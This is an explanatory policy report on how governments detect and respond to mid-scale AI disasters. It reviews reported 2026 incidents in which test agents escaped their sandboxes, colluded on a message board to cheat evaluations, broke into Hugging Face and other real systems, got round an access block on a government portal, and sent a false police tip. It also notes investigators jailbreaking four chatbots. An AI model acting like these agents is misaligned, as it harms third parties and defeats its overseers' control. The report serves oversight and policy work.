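# Government preparedness and incident response for mid-scale AI disasters

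## What is a mid-scale AI disaster, and what does it take to be ready for one?

A mid-scale AI disaster is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI), or people using it, cause harm that overwhelms ordinary services but from which society can recover. For example, hospitals might turn patients away or payments might stop for days, but the courts still sit and people still follow officials' orders. A government's response capacity is the warning systems, plans, teams, legal powers and drafted laws it has ready for such an event.

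Most research on the dangers of AI is about prevention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found very little on what to do once a system is already running outside human control. Research on government readiness is also new. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) borrows its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date.

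### How large is mid-scale?

The official term closest to "mid-scale AI disaster" is "AI disaster", for which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has proposed a draft definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes it as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope". The paper adapts this wording from general disaster management. *Definition*, from the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction (UNDRR), classes a disaster as small if it requires help from outside the affected community and large if it requires national or international help.

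Under this approach, the size of a disaster depends on the help available as well as on the harm. A week-long hospital closure is a nuisance in a city with ten other hospitals but may be a disaster in a county with no others. The OECD's draft sets no upper limit, so it would also cover an event from which a society never recovered. The term "mid-scale" adds a limit that excludes such events.

*California SB 53* (2025) gives figures for the lower end. The law covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes property losses of over $1 billion. Those figures are a political choice. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version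 of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people.

British officials use the words quite differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the register's "moderate" rating as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Sixty deaths could therefore pass the bar for catastrophe in Sacramento and rate as moderate in London. (The two scales do different jobs, since California's triggers legal duties and Britain's ranks risks against one another.)

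*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) treats an event as globally catastrophic only if it sets back human civilisation worldwide or ends it. Mid-scale disasters fall below that threshold. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power cut as catastrophic because water, communications and transport would fail in turn, and it draws on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Both countries recovered, so an AI failure of that size would still count as mid-scale.

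There is no agreed lower or upper bound for a mid-scale AI disaster. A workable range runs from somewhere near California's figures up to anything short of lasting damage to a state's ability to govern, with the functional test deciding doubtful cases. That test matters because numerical thresholds miss some harms. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both of California's thresholds. The paper also describes harms with no starting moment, such as those among the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Emergency plans are poorly suited to such harms because there is no clear moment to activate them.

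### Three causes

People may misuse a model, for instance to attack a water company or to get help with a pathogen. A system may malfunction because of a bad update or bad data and do damage until somebody turns it off. Or its operators may lose control of it in a way that is hard or impossible to reverse. California's legislators named malicious use, malfunction and loss of control in the findings that open SB 53.

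The categories of AI disaster overlap. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, argue that a simple malfunction could trigger a loss of control if the system already had enough access and permissions. In their view, this could happen even if alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, were completely solved.

Responders need to know the cause of a disaster because each cause calls for a different remedy. For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a system works against the people trying to stop it, he proposes escalating steps that end, in the worst case, with shutting down power supplies. These steps need authorisation at the level of national security. Misuse also involves a culprit, so the response includes the police and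 intelligence services.

### The emergency cycle and the five parts of response capacity

Emergency managers work in a cycle of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Gruetzemacher adds verification after detection and splits the response into two steps. Responders first contain the AI system by cutting it off from the computers, networks and power it needs. They then remove the threat before lifting the containment, because otherwise they would restore the conditions in which the trouble began.

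Reporting is the last stage of the cycle, in which investigators establish what happened and officials change their plans. (More narrowly, it means the notice a company must give the authorities during an event, which in California can be due within 24 hours or 15 days.) *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares governments by scoring them on much the same things: whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have arrangements to coordinate, whether they have held exercises and handled real incidents since 2024, and whether reviews followed.

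Response capacity has five parts, and the first is warning. Without a warning system, officials cannot tell that forty seemingly separate computer faults are one event. Wasil and colleagues proposed hotlines whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and regular government interviews with employees at frontier developers.

Before a disaster, a plan lets people settle questions they would otherwise argue about in the first hours. *The Amber Book*, the UK Government's framework for national crises, fixes roles and responsibilities in advance. A plan can also contain triggers, which are conditions agreed beforehand that put it into effect.

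No plan covers everything, so a government needs a team of people who understand the models, know whom to call at the developer, and can exercise judgement when events depart from the plan. Networks of such people are slow to build. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In all three cases, officials put the networks together during the crisis.

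The team can ask a company to switch something off, but compelling it to do so requires an emergency power, the legal authority to order urgent action before the usual procedures are complete. Governments are wary of relying on such powers. British guidance treats emergency regulations as a last resort, and *The Amber Book* tells local planners not to assume they will be available.

The fifth part is a prepared bill, a law drafted before a disaster so that legislators can pass it soon after one. Unlike the warning, plan, team and power, it would change existing law. Its use depends on a policy window, a short period when a politically blocked measure can pass. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, comes close to the idea. It recommends contingency planning for AI scenarios so that policy can move faster, and a plan to require information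 sharing and testing if voluntary arrangements fall short, though neither is quite a bill ready for a vote.

Mengesha and colleagues offer early evidence that a government may not be able to manage with only some of the parts. They drew up 28 scenarios and 65 government capabilities, each an action on a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each pairing of scenario and capability, they asked whether the capability met a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored the capability's effectiveness and side effects.

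Of the 13 capabilities the researchers assessed, all but one generally needed preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a single gap could make the response fail. Biological and cyber scenarios looked easier because existing institutions could do part of the work. Mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most methods of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Coordination helps a little in nearly every scenario, while containment helps a great deal in fewer. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two per item, so readers should treat the numbers as tentative, as the researchers do.

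### An invented example: a week without hospital scheduling

The following case is invented. About 140 hospitals in five western states, including California, use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to book operations, assign beds and fill shifts. The hospitals bought the agents from four vendors, all of which built on one developer's commercial model. On a Monday night the agents start canceling and rebooking appointments in loops, and scheduling stays down for a week.

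**Hour 0.** A night nurse notices that tomorrow's operating list is empty and calls the IT desk, which calls the vendor. Each hospital assumes the fault is local, and its duty manager leads the response. He can turn the agents off, but the schedules stay damaged. He has no contract with the developer and no way to instruct it. The developer may see odd traffic but not the cancelled operations. Gomez and colleagues identified a class of incidents like this, in which the developer observes the trigger but the harm happens outside its systems.

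**Hour 6.** Ambulances are driving farther, and calls reach the state health departments. An official in one state happens to phone a colleague in another, and they work out that the four vendors share a model. Gomez and colleagues made linking incidents a formal step in their framework, where those with a common root cause are assessed jointly. They took the idea from European Union rules that require banks and other financial firms to count related computer failures together. SB 53 has no such provision.

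Each state's emergency office now leads the response within its borders. If Washington has named a lead agency in advance, that agency leads the national response. If not, the health department, the cybersecurity agency CISA and CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards and testing, could each claim the lead. CNAS had recommended CAISI as the lead for AI risks. In Britain, under the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which department should lead and coordinates the response until one is chosen. For now, American officials can ask the developer for help, and the developer will probably give it. Aides in two state capitals have started to ask what the law requires.

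**Hour 24.** The developer thinks it has found a faulty update and offers to roll the model back for the hospital vendors. Two governors want the model shut off entirely until someone rules out an attack, but that would spread the damage because pharmacies and ambulance dispatchers also use it. SB 53's reporting provisions let California's Office of Emergency Services receive, review and pass on the developer's report, but don't let it tell the developer what to do. A federal order would need some other legal basis, and until lawyers find one, the developer decides whether to shut the model off.

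Even the duty to report is in doubt, because it depends on the cause of the incident, which nobody is sure of on the first day. California law counts three kinds of conduct towards a catastrophic risk: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or an act such as assault or theft, without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of the developer or user. A bad update fits none of these, however many people die, unless lawyers class the looping agents as a cyberattack. If the agents had escaped control, one injured patient could be enough to require a report, because the law separately lists a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

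**At hour 72**, hospitals are working from paper and rebuilding their schedules by hand. Federal and state teams must decide whether the fault is really gone and when the agents may return. Doctors will need months to work out how many patients were harmed by delays, and the count may never reach 50. By function, this is still a mid-scale disaster. It would fit the "serious" level of the British Government Communication Service's *Crisis communications operating model*, which is one below "catastrophic" and covers widespread, prolonged emergencies that cross departmental boundaries.

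Legislators now want a bill, which might give an official the power to order a rollback, require hospitals to keep a manual fallback, or extend the reporting duty to ordinary malfunctions. A committee can debate the text this week if a draft already exists. Otherwise, the first bill introduced will likely be one that somebody already wanted for other reasons.

### Two views of severity

On the continuous view, AI disasters will occur at all sizes, with larger ones rarer. Many would then be smaller than the hospital case and a few would be bigger, and a government could expect to face several mid-scale disasters before it faced one it could not survive, if it ever did. The scale that Stix and colleagues drew up for loss of control includes a middle category, "bounded" loss of control, between mere "deviation" and human extinction. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult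 but possible to contain. Stix and colleagues worked from 12 scenarios in the literature and did not estimate how likely any of them is, so their scale does not show how often mid-scale disasters would occur.

On the bimodal view, most AI failures will be either small or total, because people will stop a weak system early, while a system strong enough to defeat every attempt to stop it has no reason to stop halfway. Gruetzemacher does not claim that mid-scale disasters are rare, and most of his framework is a plan for them. But he sets apart the cases in which regaining control is impossible, and notes that a response and recovery plan is useless in those cases.

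The value of readiness depends on which view is right, because response capacity is most useful for mid-scale disasters. A hospital's IT desk can deal with a small failure, and after a total one no government remains to respond. If mid-scale disasters are fairly common, the teams and powers get regular use, and any one of the disasters may act as a warning shot, a limited disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. If they are very rare, the same money might do more good in prevention. Some of the capacity would still be useful, since a fast and lawful shutdown might stop a small failure from becoming a total one. Gruetzemacher adds that physical safeguards, such as human-controlled switches on power plants, could turn some disasters that would be impossible to respond to into very damaging ones that governments could still manage.

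## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about governments' readiness?

None of the four AI incidents covered here was a mid-scale disaster. Hospitals stayed open, and the harm was limited to stolen code and data, some hurried repairs and considerable embarrassment. The incidents are still useful evidence about readiness because in each, AI agents acted on other people's computer systems in ways their developer had not intended, and somebody had to notice, report it and deal with the consequences.

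### The four cases

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents running on those models escaped their sealed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July to look for material that would help them with the test. They copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one cluster of the company's machines.

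METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside check on that account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs of May and June and the company's response after 13 July, for which the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

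In June, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent encountered a block and worked around it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no sign of access to patient records.

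Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed the third case on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told three of its models to break into invented companies as a test. The test machines were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with a contractor left them connected, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site took it down.

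In the fourth case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for American visas through the State Department's website, and the department processed none of them. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, dates the applications to between May and August 2026. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the partisan conservative site PJ Media, puts 19 of them in August 2025, which looks like an error. The same round of disclosures revealed that a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a web form, whose spam filter caught it.

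| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government knew | When the public knew | Who contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Before 20 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September |
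| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | No date given | 30 July | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | The State Department left the forms unprocessed; Anthropic later cut internet access in tests |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The website's spam filter |

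The Medicare dates are the most reliable in the table because they come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* put these messages in order. Most of the other dates come from the developers' own statements.

### Who noticed

The public record doesn't show a government detecting the agents first in any of these cases. The FBI heard about the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, which contacted the bureau before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Most private victims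 did no better at detection. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Much of what the public knows about these incidents stems from a breach that Hugging Face's security team caught and the company disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI had its own alert on 19 July, linked the two incidents on the 20th and announced its part on the 21st. That announcement led Anthropic to start searching its own records on the 23rd, and it found its three breaches within a day. OpenAI's wider search uncovered the Medicare incident in August, and Anthropic's uncovered the visa forms incident in September. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, OpenAI might still have discovered it from its own alert, but it is less certain that the other incidents would have come to light.

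OpenAI had earlier chances to respond. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and tightened the controls. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was more critical, reporting that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

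All of those signs were inside OpenAI's network, which no government was monitoring. Officials watching from outside would have seen no evidence of trouble until Hugging Face raised the alarm. A reporting law might inform governments sooner, but in this case it would have had to cover alerts that OpenAI's own staff had not recognized as important.

Outsiders can sometimes see agents at work. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, also a private research lab, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI.

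The sample is also skewed. These cases are public largely because developers looked for them and disclosed what they found. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, few of which have been named. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The table cannot include incidents that developers never found or did not disclose, so the true delays may be longer than those listed.

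### How long the news took to arrive

OpenAI's email on 10 September came 84 days after the Medicare breach on 18 June (83 if both dates are in Australian time, when the breach took place early on 19 June). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. So for up to 55 days the company did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 more it knew but did not tell the Australian government.

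Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, but only a different decision by OpenAI, or a law requiring one, would have shortened the second. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

Both developers were quicker to tell companies than governments. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic notified its three victims after a weekend. The Philadelphia police heard nine days after Anthropic discovered the tip, the State Department perhaps after a week or two, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, after at least 29 days. These are too few cases to establish a pattern, and the government notices may have been slower because those incidents did less damage and turned up in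 much larger searches. Still, being slower to tell governments would be a bad practice in a serious emergency.

The Australian government then lost time too. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, during a daily review of the inbox. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence agency, at 5.26pm that day and took the portal offline at 6pm.

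The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of the incident on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email. The government had launched the institute early in the year to handle such issues, but it seems to have been an afterthought. A minister's aide asked by text whether Services Australia had involved the institute, learned that it had not, and suggested doing so, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

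It would be unfair to read too much into the nine days, because Services Australia had rated the incident as low-impact, and officials do not usually call the prime minister about what they think is a minor flaw in an ageing statistics site. But the agency settled on that rating early, and three days later its staff were still going through the logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI's email described. In the meantime, the government's assessment of the incident's severity depended partly on the word of OpenAI, the company responsible.

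American officials learned of Anthropic's October disclosures at different times. The Philadelphia police heard on Wednesday 7 October and the State Department on Thursday. On Friday, according to the White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic contacted the Super Intelligence Force, a unit that President Trump had created five days before to coordinate AI policy. ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the US executive branch's official term for AI since late September.) The order hardly matters for incomplete visa forms. But if the same agents had been damaging several agencies at once, somebody would have had to combine the reports, and the unit best placed to do that was the last of the three to hear.

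### Who stopped the agents

Private companies did nearly all of the containment. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI called. OpenAI stopped the tests and cut off the agents' routes to the internet. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of internal models. It then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July.

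OpenAI took nine days from the first containment measures to find the last copy, even though it owned the models, knew its own network and had the whole company working on the problem with outside help. An official who ordered a shutdown on 20 July and heard on the 23rd that it was complete would have been misinformed, even if nobody had lied. To check such a claim, a government would need its own people, or somebody it trusted, inside the company.

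Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline, which was the only clear act of containment by a government. This closed a real security vulnerability, but nearly three months after the agent had exploited it.

OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the affected companies, but no government agency. Although OpenAI may have contacted one, the omission suggests that officials did nothing during the containment that OpenAI thought worth recording.

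### What governments did next

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach on 24 September. He set up a task force to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents and launched a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate. On 6 October, Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and opened with an apology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, update them regularly, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

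The hearing got a senior executive to answer questions in public, which American legislators had not achieved with their letters, but his answers could not be checked there against independent evidence. The documents released in November, at the request of Western Australian senator Fatima Payman, were more useful for that because they showed delays by both the government and OpenAI. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had violated any Australian law.

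Members of Congress wrote to the developers for information. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee sent the first letter, asking OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking both developers for more information, including the logs. Both replied, but on 2 September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) announced that neither reply was good enough and that neither company had released its logs. Casar (2026) told Anthropic that it had skipped his question about whether it had informed any government body when its models acted outside their permitted environments.

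Two senators followed a week later. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures. According to TechSpot, Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management, with answers to 16 questions due by 1 October. These were requests, so a company that answers badly mostly risks a follow-up letter. They did have some effect, since Casar's exchange with Anthropic is the reason anyone outside the company knows that it did not answer the question about government notice.

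The Super Intelligence Force used stronger language in October. It declared that notifying victims and repairing harm was "not optional", and demanded full transparency from Anthropic and redress for those affected, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The article adds, citing Axios, that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

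Jay Clayton, who leads the force and is also director of national intelligence, said in a television interview on 17 October that officials had "immediately" told Anthropic to help the affected bodies, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. They did this after Anthropic got in touch, at least five weeks after the last of the visa forms. Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026) reports that the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems, so it is unclear what needed patching there. The instruction would make more sense for some of the other websites in the same disclosure, where agents had exploited basic flaws. In MeriTalk's report of the interview, Clayton did not say what legal authority officials had for the instruction. His force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to send the president its recommendations,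 and mandatory reporting is among the options.

Clayton said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The developers have not really disputed this. Kwon apologised, and Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It is harder to explain why the agents acted as they did, and governments depend on developers' explanations, which can change. In July Anthropic judged its three breaches to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a fuller investigation, it identified two recurring alignment problems. The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were reckless in pursuit of a task. SecurityWeek reports that by then Anthropic had added a fourth case and commissioned METR to review all four over an initial eight weeks. An official who acted on the July account would have concentrated on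 contractors and network settings, and might not have addressed the models' behaviour.

### Harder conditions

In most of these cases the agents had finished long before any official heard of them. Hugging Face is a partial exception. The breach was public from 16 July, but OpenAI was still running the same kind of test on 19 July, when agents took over another part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. During those three days the attacker was still active and nobody had identified it, so a legal power to order a shutdown would have been useless because officials would not have known whom to order. The agents had stopped attacking Hugging Face by then, though, so even this case provides little evidence of how a government would cope while the damage was still mounting.

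No developer refused to switch anything off. OpenAI and Anthropic say they stopped their tests on their own initiative. The closest thing to a refusal was over the logs, where the companies largely got their way. These cases are weak evidence about a real emergency, in which a government would push harder and a company would have more to lose by resisting. But they include no example of an official compelling a frontier developer to do anything.

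The cases also put little strain on anyone. Services Australia had to deal with one flaw in one website, and it could let a weekend pass. It did not have to choose which victims to help first or explain to frightened people what was happening. In a mid-scale disaster, officials would learn of the harm much sooner, because people would notice it without an email. But they might not learn the cause any sooner, and the message explaining it could still go to the wrong inbox. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email, while in the invented hospital case two governors were demanding a shutdown after 24 hours.

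## How would a government learn that an AI emergency had begun?

A government can learn of an AI emergency from others, such as a developer, a victim or an employee, or its own officials can find signs of one by testing models and monitoring how they behave. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the public had learned of recent incidents from AI companies, firms that those companies' AI agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. Officials who want earlier warning can do more testing and monitoring themselves or require others to report sooner.

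### Testing and monitoring

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing. They asked two of the platforms about a mass-casualty explosives attack and two about an attack on the electrical grid. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though it agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

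Tests like these show that an attacker could get help from a chatbot, but not whether anyone is doing so. The public also couldn't read about the spring tests until 18 November. Britain's AI Security Institute gets access to major American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The institute can therefore find a dangerous capability before customers have it, but this access may come too late for incidents that begin while a developer is still testing a model, as several did this year.

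The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes something closer to continuous monitoring. It borrows a method called indications and warning from intelligence agencies. Analysts list behaviours that would suggest a threat was developing (indicators), then look for documented cases of them (indications). The paper's seven indicators for loss of control are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

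The findings set a warning level from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research and controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level 5, controls have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The year 2026 is hard to place on this scale because agents from more than one developer got into live systems, but mostly during tests.

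A scale like this could help a government decide when to hire staff or hold an exercise. It would be less useful during an emergency, because the level rises as evidence accumulates. The method suits the gradual loss of control that the institute expects, but a fast failure might be over before anyone had revised the rating.

Most of the evidence is also inside the companies. California collects a little of it. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), explains that large frontier developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They could alert officials to a growing risk, but they rely on the developer's assessment of itself.

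### The reporting duties

Three American states have passed reporting laws for frontier developers, and the European Union has its own.

| Law | Status | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | OES; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
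| New York RAISE Act | From the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | In force | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office |

California's incident report can be short. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports, but the state's Office of Emergency Services is only required to review those from developers. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so most people will learn of them only through an anonymised annual summary, which begins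 in 2027. Employees have a separate route within the company, where large developers must let staff raise catastrophic risks anonymously, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

California's penalties are modest. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per event, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. The article lists a maximum of $30 million for repeat offences in New York's bill, but the version the governor signed in December 2025 reduced that to $3 million. The EU can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

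The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the fines. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to the site, SB 53 covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as dangerously deceptive behaviour, injury or death. San Francisco Public Press adds that legislators had narrowed a duty to report hacking to cases where physical harm occurred. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold, which New York and Illinois will share. Those two states will get reports faster, but only about the same narrow class of events.

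OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta point out that it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

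The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, is more exact. The version published in July 2025 allows two days for an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Under these deadlines, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report its part in the attack.

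### Proposals for wider and faster reporting

In November a panel of four experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, CalMatters reports. Newsom's office also proposed widening the range of incidents that developers must report (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not binding (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), but Newsom says his administration has drafted the legislation and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

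Congress has at least two bills on reporting AI incidents. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes one from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department. They would have to report, among other things, attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and evidence that a model can speed up the development of stronger ones. Some dangers would have to be reported before anyone suffered harm.

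The other bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with support from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties for the largest developers include incident reporting and independent audits. An updated version extends the reporting to near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so its definitions could replace theirs.

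The White House has spoken strongly about disclosing AI incidents, but mandatory reporting is still only an option that its Super Intelligence Force is considering. In October the force called disclosure a national security obligation, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A week later Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted the force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process.

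The day after that appointment, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. A near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer observes that Anthropic's visa applications look a lot like a control incident, though nobody hacked anything. These definitions fit the events of 2026 far better than SB 53's, but no developer has to use them.

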